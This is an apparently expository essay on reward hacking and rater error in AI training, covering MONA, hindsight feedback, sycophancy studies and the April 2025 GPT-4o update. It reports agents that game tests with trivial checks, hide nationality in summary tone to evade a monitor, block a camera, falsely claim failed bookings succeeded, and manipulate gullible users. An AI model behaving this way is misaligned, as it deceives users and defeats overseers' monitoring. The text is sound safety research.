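A person who rates a hypothetical action also has to guess what the agent would do next and how well, rather than watching it finish what it started. Whether a robot should jump across a gap, for example, depends on how likely it is to land safely. Ideally, ratings would reflect how the current agent is likely to continue, and change as it improves. The network in REALab instead gave ratings that roughly assumed perfect play after the rated action.

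### An experiment that would settle the matter

Researchers could settle part of the question with little effort using CHERRL. For each prompt, they would draw two replies from the model, treat one as the taken action and the other as the query, and train only on the query's score. They would add the bonus in one of three ways: whenever the taken reply contains self-praise, only when both replies do, or whenever the query does. If the theory is right, a model trained this way will learn to exploit the third kind of bonus but not the first. With the second kind, the result should depend on how common self-praise is at the start. If self-praise lowers the ordinary score by 0.05 and the bonus is 0.5, self-praise should increase only if more than 10 percent of replies contain it at the start.

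Finding out whether people can supply the necessary ratings requires a test with people. Language-model assistants could do office tasks for volunteers and send them messages, some of which might influence their ratings. One group of assistants would learn from ratings of the actions they took, and another from the same number of ratings of separately drawn actions. A third group would learn from the ratings of a panel that never saw the messages, similar to the secure rewards in REALab. The same panel would judge the final behaviour of all three groups, and each group would include enough training runs to measure the variation between runs.

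If the decoupled assistants did about as well as the third group and the coupled ones did worse, that would be a good reason to use separate sampling in practice. If the decoupled assistants also fell short, the volunteers' ratings could show why. If volunteers inflated their ratings only for the kind of action that a message had promoted, that would suggest corruption that favours its own query. If volunteers who had received no messages also misjudged the hypothetical actions, the problem would be that it is hard to rate something that never happened.

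## Whether raters should judge before or after the outcome

Raters who score an action before its outcome have to predict the consequences. Waiting lets them observe the consequences instead, but by then the agent may have influenced what they can observe.

The two-action example shows both risks. Suppose action A is honest work that deserves a rating of 1. Action B achieves nothing by itself but lets the agent cheat at the next step and collect a reward of 10. A rater who judges B immediately sees no use in it and gives it 0. If both actions have a probability of 0.5, the expected update to the log-odds of B is −0.25, which makes cheating less likely. If the rater waits and the result of the cheating looks real, B gets 10 and the update is +2.25. An agent that adds up rewards over time with γ = 1 gets the same +2.25.

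Now suppose B is a sales pitch for a product that doesn't work. A rater who believes the pitch gives it 2, and the update is +0.25, towards the pitch. After trying the product, the rater gives the pitch 0, and the update is −0.25. The better time to ask therefore depends on whether the rater's forecast or the visible outcome is more misleading.

### Myopic training on far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, argue for judging early. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. An ordinary reinforcement learner looks for the action a in state s that maximizes

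r(s,a) + expected sum of later rewards

A MONA agent looks for the action that maximizes

r_I(s,a) + r_A(s,a)

Here r_I is the action's immediate reward, and r_A is an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The forecast can come from one person, a learned model or a research project, but it must not use what happened after the agent acted. In the policy gradient version, the software splits each recorded episode into one-step episodes, adds r_A to each step's immediate reward and updates the policy as usual.

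Christiano had a similar aim in proposing approval-directed agents. Such an agent can learn long plans, but only through the forecasts of an overseer who understands the purpose of each step.

Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two ways of earning a high reward for behaviour that the designers don't want. In one-step reward hacking, a single bad action gets a high reward. In multi-step reward hacking, the high total reward requires at least two steps. MONA addresses only the multi-step kind.

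Their main theorem identifies what an agent has an incentive to control, using a diagram in which arrows run from each quantity to those it influences. An agent has an incentive to control a quantity if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that quantity, to something it is trained to maximize. Such paths run through all later states and rewards for an ordinary agent, but only through the current step's state, reward and approval for a MONA agent. The MONA agent therefore gains nothing by preparing a later hack, but it still gains by convincing the overseer that its action will turn out well.

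The theorem doesn't guarantee good behaviour. An agent may take the first step of a hack because that step earns approval for another reason, or because of habits from earlier training.

### An agent that writes its own tests

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024, solved Python problems by first writing ten tests, each with an input and its expected output, and then writing a program to pass them. A fixed copy of the model gave each test 1 point if the input was valid and the output correct, 0.3 if only one of these was true, and 0 otherwise. The copy wasn't instructed to check whether the tests covered the whole problem. The program earned the share of the tests that it passed, minus 0.002 points per character, so cutting 100 characters raised its score as much as passing two more tests.

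The model was already so good at these problems that training would have improved it little, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer. They ran ordinary training and MONA ten times each, using the same scores, except that ordinary training also credited the tests with the program's later score.

With ordinary training, the agent got high training scores, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. After about 500 training steps, it typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting task, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already sorted, and its program returned the input unchanged. Later in training, its programs usually returned a constant. The MONA agents had lower training scores but did better on the separate tests. For the sorting task, their programs called Python's sorting function.

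A trivial test can be perfectly correct, so it isn't obvious why MONA agents wrote better ones. When the podcast host Daniel Filan raised this point in a 2025 interview, David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, said the model that rated the tests probably also favoured comprehensive ones, although its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. The team didn't try rewarding correctness alone, in which case MONA would give the agent no reason either to switch to trivial tests or to avoid them. MONA's success here may therefore depend on a rater with at least a slight preference for good tests.

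### Nationality hidden in loan summaries

The same language model also handled invented loan applications. It first wrote a summary that was supposed to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application after reading only the summary. A monitor, another copy of the model, penalized summaries that mentioned or hinted at nationality.

The researchers designed the data to reward the agent for using nationality. They labelled an application "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" if it didn't, then reversed a random 30 percent of the labels. They made every applicant with an "accept" label Welsh and every other applicant English. Nationality therefore predicts the label perfectly, while whether income exceeds expenses predicts it 70 percent of the time. A decision that matches the label earns +1 and any other earns −1, so an agent that uses only income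 and expenses can average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while one that knows the nationality can average 1.

In five runs of ordinary training, the agent scored above 0.4, even though the monitor found almost nothing to penalize. The agent's summaries used a more negative tone for English applicants. They might, for example, stress that the credit history was missing. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the agent's score dropped sharply. In five runs of MONA, the agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

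The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce a hidden code, but it's weaker evidence that the monitor caused the agent to hide information. In one version, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so it rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The agent still hid the information in the tone. Farquhar and colleagues think the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality even before training.

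Some of the hacking also required only one step. The researchers gave the agent's summaries to a frozen copy of the model, which training didn't change. Early in ordinary training, the frozen copy's decisions earned nearly as much reward as the agent's own, so the tone of the summaries was enough to influence a model that had never learned the code. Later, the agent's decisions earned much more than the frozen copy's, a sign that its two steps had become coordinated.

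Ordinary training doesn't always find a multi-step strategy. In an auction game that Farquhar and colleagues report as inconclusive, two agents could have divided the auctions between them and won each for a penny. Under ordinary training, the agents tried signals, such as opening with a bid of 0.0001 or 0.01, but ended up bidding up to their limits, just as they did with MONA.

### Longer horizons and worse forecasts

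In a small grid world, the researchers could vary how far ahead the agent was trained to look and how good the forecasts were. The agent's task is to push one of two boxes into a hole. The episode ends when a camera detects a box falling in. Each box earns +1, and each step subtracts 0.01. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push in both. The reward for the second box equals the penalty for 100 extra steps, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps, so the hack increases the total reward whenever there is time for it.

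The approval was the value of each state for an agent that pushes in exactly one box, with random noise added in some versions. With accurate approval and a horizon of one step (MONA), the agent did the task as intended. Longer horizons made the agent more likely to block the camera. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, it performed well without hacking at some horizons.

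Without any approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but it avoided the hack better than it did with very noisy approval, so a very bad forecast can be less safe than no forecast.

In another version, the agent needed up to three translucent boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be without leading to hacking. In practice, designers won't know how many steps a hack takes, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend choosing the horizon conservatively.

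MONA also worked when the agent had already learned to hack. The researchers started with a neural network that always blocked the camera, and MONA trained it to do the task properly in about as many steps as a new network needed. This is good evidence that MONA changes the incentive and doesn't just keep the agent from discovering the hack.

### Approval from a frozen model

Designers could let a frozen model finish the task and use its final reward as the approval, instead of asking an overseer for a forecast. The agent's later behaviour then doesn't affect the score, as in decoupled approval. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task. The agent wrote a summary, a frozen model made the decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary.

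The hacking came back, even though the agent could no longer coordinate with its future self. The agent again learned to write more negative summaries for English applicants, and these led the frozen model to reject them.

In the two-action example, let q be the probability that the frozen model carries out the cheating that B makes possible. B's average approval is 10q, and the expected update is 0.25 × (10q − 1). Training therefore favours B when q exceeds 0.1, even if the frozen model cheats only by accident.

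The more an approval depends on real outcomes, the more it resembles an ordinary long-term reward. Farquhar and colleagues consider it one of the safest options for overseers to ask whether the action would help them finish the task themselves. This option is also the most restrictive, since it rules out plans the overseers couldn't carry out. The researchers expect it will often be better for overseers to predict how useful the action will be if the agent continues the task.

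Overseers could also consult a prediction market, in which people bet on the final reward. But in the loan task, some traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly bet on a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why the predicted reward was high.

### The case for hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that raters should see an outcome before they judge. They studied chatbots that advise customers, for example on which television to buy. The chatbot can see the features of three products, but the customer has to ask about them. A customer who needs 8K resolution may be delighted when the chatbot says a cheap television has it, and find out only after buying the television that it doesn't.

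Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation shows the rater a simulated outcome before asking for a rating. A language model plays the customer, decides whether to buy, is told whether the product meets the requirement and then compares two conversations. The chatbot can influence what the customer buys, but not the features of the product. The simulator can also work without seeing the conversation, which makes its errors independent of what the chatbot said, so the chatbot can't gain by trying to distort them.

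The simulation must run long enough to show the consequences. Liang and colleagues prove that what remains unseen after N further steps can change the difference in value between two policies by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 for N = 0, about 1.1 for N = 20 and about 0.05 for N = 50.

The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each type of advice and measured how well the customer did. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable one scored the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid. When a 7-billion-parameter Llama model learned from immediate ratings through a reward model, its average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the customer's score was −0.71. With hindsight ratings, its average rating was only 0.41,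 but the customer's score was +0.18. Even with the chatbot's own, smaller model as the simulator, the customer's score was +0.12.

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model on 200 people shopping in ten scenarios. Participants rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could return the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
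|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Customer's score | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Early ratings failed here because people liked both chatbots about equally until they knew what they had bought (first row). The difference in the customers' scores is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 4 × 10⁻⁸), although ten scenarios is a small sample of shopping decisions. A language model gave the ratings used for training, so the study doesn't show how well training would work with hindsight ratings from people, even though people tested the trained chatbots.

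The effect was small on a separate test of sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. The model's score, where lower is better, was 0.685 before training, 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.667 after training on hindsight ratings.

Farquhar and colleagues reply that sycophancy is a one-step hack, and that letting raters see outcomes makes multi-step hacks possible. For future systems far more capable than people, they consider it safer to keep relying on raters' forecasts and to deal with one-step hacks by other means, such as tools that help raters check difficult work.

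The frozen-model experiment is cited as an example of how hindsight feedback can fail, but it used biased labels to score the outcome, and nobody looked at how the decision was made. A person who saw a sound application rejected might have objected. In the shopping study, by contrast, the report of whether a product met the requirement was always correct. Each experiment supports its paper's method under conditions that suit that method.

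### The dispute over myopic training

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued against myopic training in 2020, before MONA existed. His main point was that approval is useful only if the rater has already taken the consequences into account. To train an agent to play Go well, a rater would have to understand the value of every move, whereas an ordinary reward only has to record who won.

He also showed that any approval function M can be turned into a reward for a far-sighted agent:

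R(s,a,s′) = M(s,a) − γ max M(s′,a′)

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Suppose an action has an approval of 5, the best action in the next state has an approval of 4, and γ = 0.9. The reward is then 5 − 3.6 = 1.4. Adding the discounted value of the next state, 3.6, gives 5 again. A far-sighted agent trained on R and a myopic agent trained on M therefore have the same best policy. If planning helps one of them to find it, planning also helps the other.

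Shah, who later worked on MONA, agreed that myopic training needn't produce an agent that thinks only about the present. He defended it by arguing that mistakes in approval are less dangerous than mistakes in rewards. An agent that maximizes a slightly wrong reward may find a disastrous plan that scores well. With approval, a person would have to approve the steps of that plan. He gave the example of a boat-racing program that earned reward by going round in circles, which a human judge would not have approved of.

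Ngo answered that an overseer who can spot a bad step can also punish it with a negative reward. An overseer who approves of actions because they will lead to more berries will also approve of gaining power if that leads to more berries. Shah thought that people often judge actions without working out all the consequences, and that overseers with help from AI could stay more capable than the agents they train. Ngo doubted that such judgements would be enough to train an agent that invents new strategies.

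The equivalence holds only if the agent can't influence its own ratings, as Ngo acknowledged. If it can raise its ratings at certain moments, a far-sighted agent will seek out those moments, while a myopic one has no incentive to. The agents in REALab behaved this way.

But Ngo thought that manipulation could affect forecasts too. In his example, which Filan put to Lindner, an AI system writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and the rater judges the first paragraph by imagining how the book will continue. If the imagined book contains persuasive propaganda for AI, it may win over the rater, who then approves the first paragraph. Ngo added that a rater who can't imagine the rest in enough detail to be manipulated probably can't judge complicated but legitimate plans either, such as building a rocket.

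Lindner accepted that a manipulative policy could earn the highest approval in such a case, but he thought training was much less likely to find it. The agent would need to prepare the manipulation before receiving any reward for it, unless the first step also looked good for some other reason. Filan replied with the example of an agent that makes chemicals. If a chemical makes the rater slightly light-headed and cheerful, the rater may foresee rating it highly later and so approve it now. Each small increase in the effect would then earn more approval. Lindner agreed that MONA would fail in this case, because the rater's forecast took the future rating into account.

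Filan thinks a rater is dangerous only when they foresee the high reward but not the trick behind it. Lindner expects this to be rare for people who think a plan through step by step, but more likely for a prediction market.

Shah suggested a compromise, in which the overseer watches the whole trajectory and then gives each step its own approval score. This helps when an action is hard to judge immediately. For example, the overseer may not know whether an email was a good idea until the reply arrives. Ngo called the method semi-myopia and pointed out that if the agent's steps lead the overseer to overrate the final result, the overseer will approve all the steps that led there. Training then reinforces those steps, even though the algorithm trains each one only on its own score. Shah agreed that if designers worry about manipulation within a certain number of steps, they should collect the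 ratings before the agent has taken that many.

### The costs of judging early

MONA agents can't easily learn good plans that no overseer would recognize. The standard example is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, and the champion Lee Sedol. The move baffled experts at first but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think a MONA agent would probably not have learned it. Filan is less sure, because commentators took the move seriously once they saw it, and judging a move is easier than inventing it.

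According to a theorem in *MONA*, if the approval for an action equals the value that an expert would go on to achieve after it, an agent that maximizes approval perfectly does at least as well as the expert. At every step, the agent can choose the action after which the expert would do best, even if the expert wouldn't have chosen that action. The theorem doesn't show how much better than the expert the agent can get.

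Filan suggested training a Go program myopically on the position judgements of a program that plays like a strong amateur, then measuring how far the new program surpasses the amateur-level one. Because Go has a correct score, this would measure the loss in performance without the complication of reward hacking.

MONA also offers no protection against one-step hacks. In the coding task, the agent could write a program that recognized each of its ten test inputs and returned the expected output without solving the problem. This sometimes happened, and the penalty for length limited how often it did. In ordinary training, though, the same penalty gave the agent an extra incentive to write trivial tests, because a program that returns its input unchanged is shorter than one that sorts it.

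The size of a step matters for the same reason. If a step is a whole day's work, an agent can do a lot of damage within it. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, but they don't know how small that is for a very capable agent.

They recommended better monitoring instead of MONA for the systems of early 2025. They also warned against using the monitor's verdict as a reward in ordinary training, because a capable agent could learn to hide the behavior the monitor is meant to detect.

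### Crossing the two conditions

The shopping task could provide a fairer comparison if researchers varied the two conditions that the earlier experiments held fixed. Half of the raters would get the product's data sheet in advance, so they could predict whether a purchase would be suitable. In half of the runs, the chatbot would write the report from which raters learn how the purchase turned out, giving it a chance to mislead them.

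Under each of the four combinations, researchers would train one chatbot on ratings given before the purchase, one on ratings given after the report, and one on ratings given after an outcome simulated by a model that never sees the chatbot's messages. People would give all the ratings, with the same number for each chatbot. The researchers would then compute the customers' scores from the true product data.

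Early ratings should do best when raters have the data sheet and the chatbot writes the report, and late ratings when raters lack the data sheet and the report is reliable. The most informative case is when raters can neither foresee the outcome nor trust the report. If the simulated outcome still led to good advice there, hindsight would be useful even with an agent that can distort the evidence. If all three chatbots gave bad advice, raters would need a better source of information, because changing when they rate would not be enough.

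## How raters' errors reach the policy

Raters make mistakes whether they judge before the outcome or after it. Some of these mistakes have no effect on what the agent learns, some only slow it down, and some change what it learns. To tell them apart, we can write

rating = merit + error

where merit is the rating that the action properly deserves. The average policy gradient update is the covariance of the rating and the score function, so it splits into two parts:

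Cov(merit, score function) + Cov(error, score function)

An error therefore changes the average update only if, for a given prompt, it depends on which reply the policy drew.

### Errors that cancel, average out or steer

In the two-action example, A has a merit of 1 and B a merit of 0. When each is chosen with probability 0.5, the average update to the log-odds of B is −0.25. If raters are equally lenient towards every reply to a prompt, their leniency acts as a baseline and doesn't change this average. Raters who grow stricter as the learner improves don't change it either, as long as each rating counts only for its own action.

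If different people rate different replies, differences in their leniency add noise to the updates. Suppose a random half of raters add 1 to every rating and the other half subtract 1. The average update is still −0.25, but the standard deviation of a single update rises from 0.25 to 0.56. Averaging the updates from five ratings brings it back to 0.25.

An error that all raters share about one kind of reply biases the policy's updates. If every rater adds 1.5 points to B because it agrees with the user, B gets 1.5 and A gets 1. The average update is then +0.125, towards B, the worse reply. Collecting more ratings makes the estimate of this average more precise but doesn't correct the error.

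Leniency can also affect what the policy learns if lenient and strict raters see different replies. Suppose an accurate rater would give reply A 1 point and reply B 0, while a lenient rater adds 2 points to everything. If the lenient rater scores 20 percent of the As and 80 percent of the Bs, and the accurate rater scores the rest, the average rating is 1.4 for A and 1.6 for B. Training then favours B, although both raters score A one point higher. This could happen if a company sends all its technical replies to stricter experts. Assigning raters to replies at random prevents it.

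When one person compares both replies, their leniency cancels out, but careless answers given at random still shrink the estimated reward gap, though they don't reverse it. With a true gap of 1, attentive raters choose the better reply 73 percent of the time. If raters answer at random in a fifth of cases, that share falls to 68 percent and the estimated gap falls to 0.78.

### How an error of 0.5 multiplies the odds by 148

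Chatbot training usually includes a penalty for departing from the starting model. For each prompt, it maximizes

Σ π(y) r(y) − τ Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

Here r(y) is the recorded reward of reply y, π₀ is the starting model, τ is the strength of the penalty, and the second sum is the KL divergence. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the derivative with respect to each π(y) has to equal the same constant μ at the maximum:

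r(y) − τ log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − τ = μ

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/τ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the expression for B by the one for A removes Z:

π(B)/π(A) = π₀(B)/π₀(A) × exp((r(B) − r(A))/τ)

An error of 0.5 in favour of B adds 0.5 to r(B). With τ = 0.1, it multiplies the odds of B by exp(0.5/0.1) = e⁵, or about 148. If A and B are equally good and equally likely at the start, B ends up with a probability of 99.3 percent. If B starts at 1 percent, it ends up at 60 percent.

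| Penalty strength τ | Effect on the odds of an error of 0.5 | Effect on the odds of a merit gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 1.6 | × 2.7 |
| 0.5 | × 2.7 | × 7.4 |
| 0.1 | × 148 | × 22,026 |

A stronger penalty reduces the effect of errors, but it also reduces the effect of merit, because the formula contains only their sum.

A slight preference for longer replies can make the policy's replies much longer. Suppose raters give an extra 0.1 points per 100 words regardless of content, and the lengths of the starting model's replies are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 200 words. The average length then rises by the bonus per word times the variance, divided by τ. With τ = 0.1, the increase is 0.001 × 40,000 / 0.1 = 400 words. A preference for confident wording is amplified in the same way. If raters give an extra 0.5 points for sounding certain, the probability of a bluff relative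 to an equally good reply that admits doubt is multiplied by 148.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use this formula to work out when training increases agreement with users' false beliefs. The change in the probability of agreeing equals the covariance, under the starting model, between agreeing and exp(r/τ), divided by Z. With a strong penalty, the direction of the change depends on whether agreeing replies have a higher average reward than correcting ones. If the starting model almost always corrects the user, or almost never does, the change is small.

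With a weak penalty, a few very high rewards can matter more than the average. Suppose every correcting reply scores 1, while 90 percent of agreeing replies score 0 and 10 percent score 2, for an average of 0.2. If the starting model agrees half the time, training lowers the share of agreeing replies to 38 percent at τ = 1 and 46 percent at τ = 0.5, but raises it to 85 percent at τ = 0.25.

Agreement doesn't necessarily get a higher average reward when most raters prefer it, either. Shapira and colleagues show that, if the Bradley-Terry model fits, the average log-odds of raters preferring agreement, taken across pairs of agreeing and correcting replies, determines which kind of reply has the higher average reward. If 60 percent of raters prefer agreement in nine out of ten pairs but only 1 percent do in the tenth, agreement wins 54 percent of all votes but has a lower average reward than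 correction.

### Do raters prefer agreement?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provide the classic evidence in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies from an Anthropic dataset on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, then used the features to predict which reply the raters had preferred. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, but raters also tended to prefer truthful replies.

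Even a six-point rise in raters' preference for one action over another, from 50 to 56 percent, creates a reward gap of 0.24. With τ = 0.1, this gap multiplies the policy's odds of choosing the preferred action over the other by 11.

Sharma and colleagues also tested 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they selected, from 4,096 attempts, a convincing reply that agreed with the user. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored this reply above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply scored higher 45 percent of the time. Five crowdworkers without internet access judged each pair. They also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

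Agreeing with a user is an error only if the user is wrong, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded whether each user's claim deserved agreement. In all three datasets they examined, the preferred reply was more agreeable than the other in a larger share of pairs than it was less agreeable. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which sampled raters from five countries. In each dataset, the two replies were most often equally agreeable.

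The difference varied much more between datasets when the claims were moral or interpersonal and wrong. It was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. So only some groups of raters favour unwarranted agreement.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people favour agreement more when they rate replies to their own prompts, because they may share the mistake in the prompt. The Chatbot Arena result fits this, but the three datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions, so comparing them doesn't test the conjecture.

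### Does training amplify the preference?

Shapira and colleagues measured reward models' preference for agreement using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts.

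They then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies grew, the chosen reply agreed with the mistake more often on prompts where agreement scored higher, and less often on the others. Harder optimization therefore increased or reduced sycophancy depending on the reward model's error on each prompt.

Sharma and colleagues had earlier found similarly mixed results. Using the Claude 2 reward model to choose the best of up to 32 replies reduced how often a model repeated users' mistakes, but reinforcement learning with the same reward model increased it. The models were already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began.

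Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) followed up on that last point in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They tested three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters after every stage of training. A model is first pretrained on large amounts of text, then learns to imitate example replies in supervised fine-tuning, and then trains on preferences. The figures below are percentages averaged over the three models.

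| Test of sycophancy | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer under pressure | 67.8 | 54.9 | 52.3 | 52.1 |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 71.7 | 85.4 | 88.5 | 92.9 |
| Protects the user's self-image | 47.2 | 78.3 | 78.6 | 78.4 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points. One of the largest later increases, from 81.8 to 93.5 percent on stated opinions, came when the model OLMo 3 trained on tasks whose answers were checked automatically.

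This is good evidence against the assumption that preference training always causes most of a model's sycophancy, but raters may still be partly responsible. Developers often fine-tune new models on replies from existing chatbots, so an earlier model's raters may influence a new model through those replies. The three models also learned from preferences with DPO or a similar method, and a long run of reinforcement learning might increase sycophancy more.

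### Replies that mislead raters

Raters can also make more mistakes as training goes on, because the policy learns which of its own errors they miss. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) had people check answers from models before and after training on human feedback. The models were never told to mislead anyone, but after training, the checkers' false positive rate (how often they accepted a wrong answer as correct) rose by 24 percent on questions about texts and by 18 percent on programming tasks.

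A rater who reasons well can still go wrong if part of what happened is hidden. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, proved what form the resulting failures take. In AXRP's episode 33, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, their co-author Emmons illustrates the proof with a child who wants to play but has to clean the house. The numbers here are invented:

| What the child does | True value | Value the parents believe | Overestimate | Underestimate |
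|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans properly, out of sight | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Sweeps the dirt under the sofa | 4 | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| Cleans, but keeps carrying the broom past the television | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Training on the parents' ratings rewards the believed value, so it favours either of the last two rows over the first. In every row,

believed value = true value + overestimate − underestimate

If a policy has the highest believed value but not the highest true value, its true value is lower than that of the truly best policy and its believed value is at least as high. It must therefore increase the rater's overestimate, reduce the rater's underestimate, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first failure *deceptive inflation* and the second *overjustification*, in which the agent sacrifices some true value to show the rater how well it is doing.

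The definitions don't require intent on the agent's part. The theorem assumes that training finds the policy with the highest believed value, and it doesn't establish how often either failure occurs. Overjustification may be worthwhile if it helps designers see what a system is doing. Showing raters the outcome first helps only if the outcome reveals what they missed.

### Users who are easy to manipulate

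An error that few raters make can still do harm if the model can distinguish those raters from the rest. Suppose 2 percent of users rate a harmful reply 0.5 points too high. Averaged over all users, the error is 0.01 points, which at τ = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the reply by only 1.1. But if the model can distinguish these users, it can apply the full 0.5-point error to them, which multiplies their odds of getting the reply by 148.

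Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, produced this effect in simulated conversations where other language models played the users. They repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate conversations that got a thumbs up and avoid those that got a thumbs down. In one setting, users asked for help with personal problems, and some gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour such as drug use. Notes from earlier conversations showed which users were gullible.

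Even when only 2 percent of the users were gullible, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving the others appropriate advice. It received nearly identical messages from two versions of a chef who kept losing his temper, one independent and one gullible. It praised the independent version for admitting the problem and told the gullible version that his wife should be more submissive.

In a second setting, the chatbot's booking tool always failed and users couldn't see the error message, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In a third, users who took a harmful step, such as skipping their medication, felt good afterwards and gave better ratings, so the chatbot learned to leave out the risks. In the fourth, it learned to agree with users' political views, however extreme.

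Standard tests missed much of this behavior. Scores for sycophancy and toxicity often barely changed after training, and when 2 percent of users were gullible, the difference disappeared. Tests that average over ordinary prompts rarely include the cues that trigger the harmful replies.

It is unclear whether real users would reward such replies so consistently, though Williams and colleagues think a small minority plausibly would. They also point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid raters who judge it, so it can't adapt to them individually. Even without further training, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models when Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching user profile directly before the question.

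### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT with an updated version on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, 27 April, the company had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

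OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), published on 2 May, gives more detail. The GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked useful individually, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI also said that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift.

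A small change in weights can make the combined reward favor flattery. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering reply 0.2 points lower than an honest one, while users rate it 1 point higher. With a weight of 0.9 on the main signal and 0.1 on user ratings, the flattering reply's combined reward is 0.08 points lower than the honest one's. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, it is 0.04 points higher. At τ = 0.1, the odds of flattery become 0.45 times their starting value under the first weights and 1.5 times under the second.

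Before the launch, OpenAI had also tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and relied on the positive results. Users' approval was part of both the training and the test, so the test was unlikely to expose a flaw in that approval.

OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that removed one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The episode still shows that sycophancy can increase quickly without raters becoming less careful, because the company had changed how much each signal counted.

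### Harmless and useful errors

The 148-fold increase assumes that training runs until the policy reaches its optimum. In a shorter run, the path matters too, and some errors have no effect or even help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied this for a simple policy in which each reply has its own adjustable score, or logit. Under the average policy gradient, the logit of reply y changes at the rate

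π(y) × (r(y) − average reward)

A wrong reward is usually harmless if it stays below the average reward, because training still makes the reply less likely. Errors in rating very improbable replies also matter little unless training runs for a long time.

A rating error can help when a mediocre reply is much more likely than the best one. Suppose the best reply has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.01, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.2, and all the others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62. The logit of the best reply rises at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 and that of the mediocre one at 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.28, more than 17 times as fast. The policy then concentrates on the mediocre reply and can stay there for a long time. If raters wrongly give the mediocre reply −1, its logit falls slightly, and the policy moves directly towards the best reply.

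A moderately good rating for a bad but common reply is harmful even if the best reply still gets the highest rating, because it delays the policy in learning to favor the best reply. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long when the best reply is rare enough at the start.

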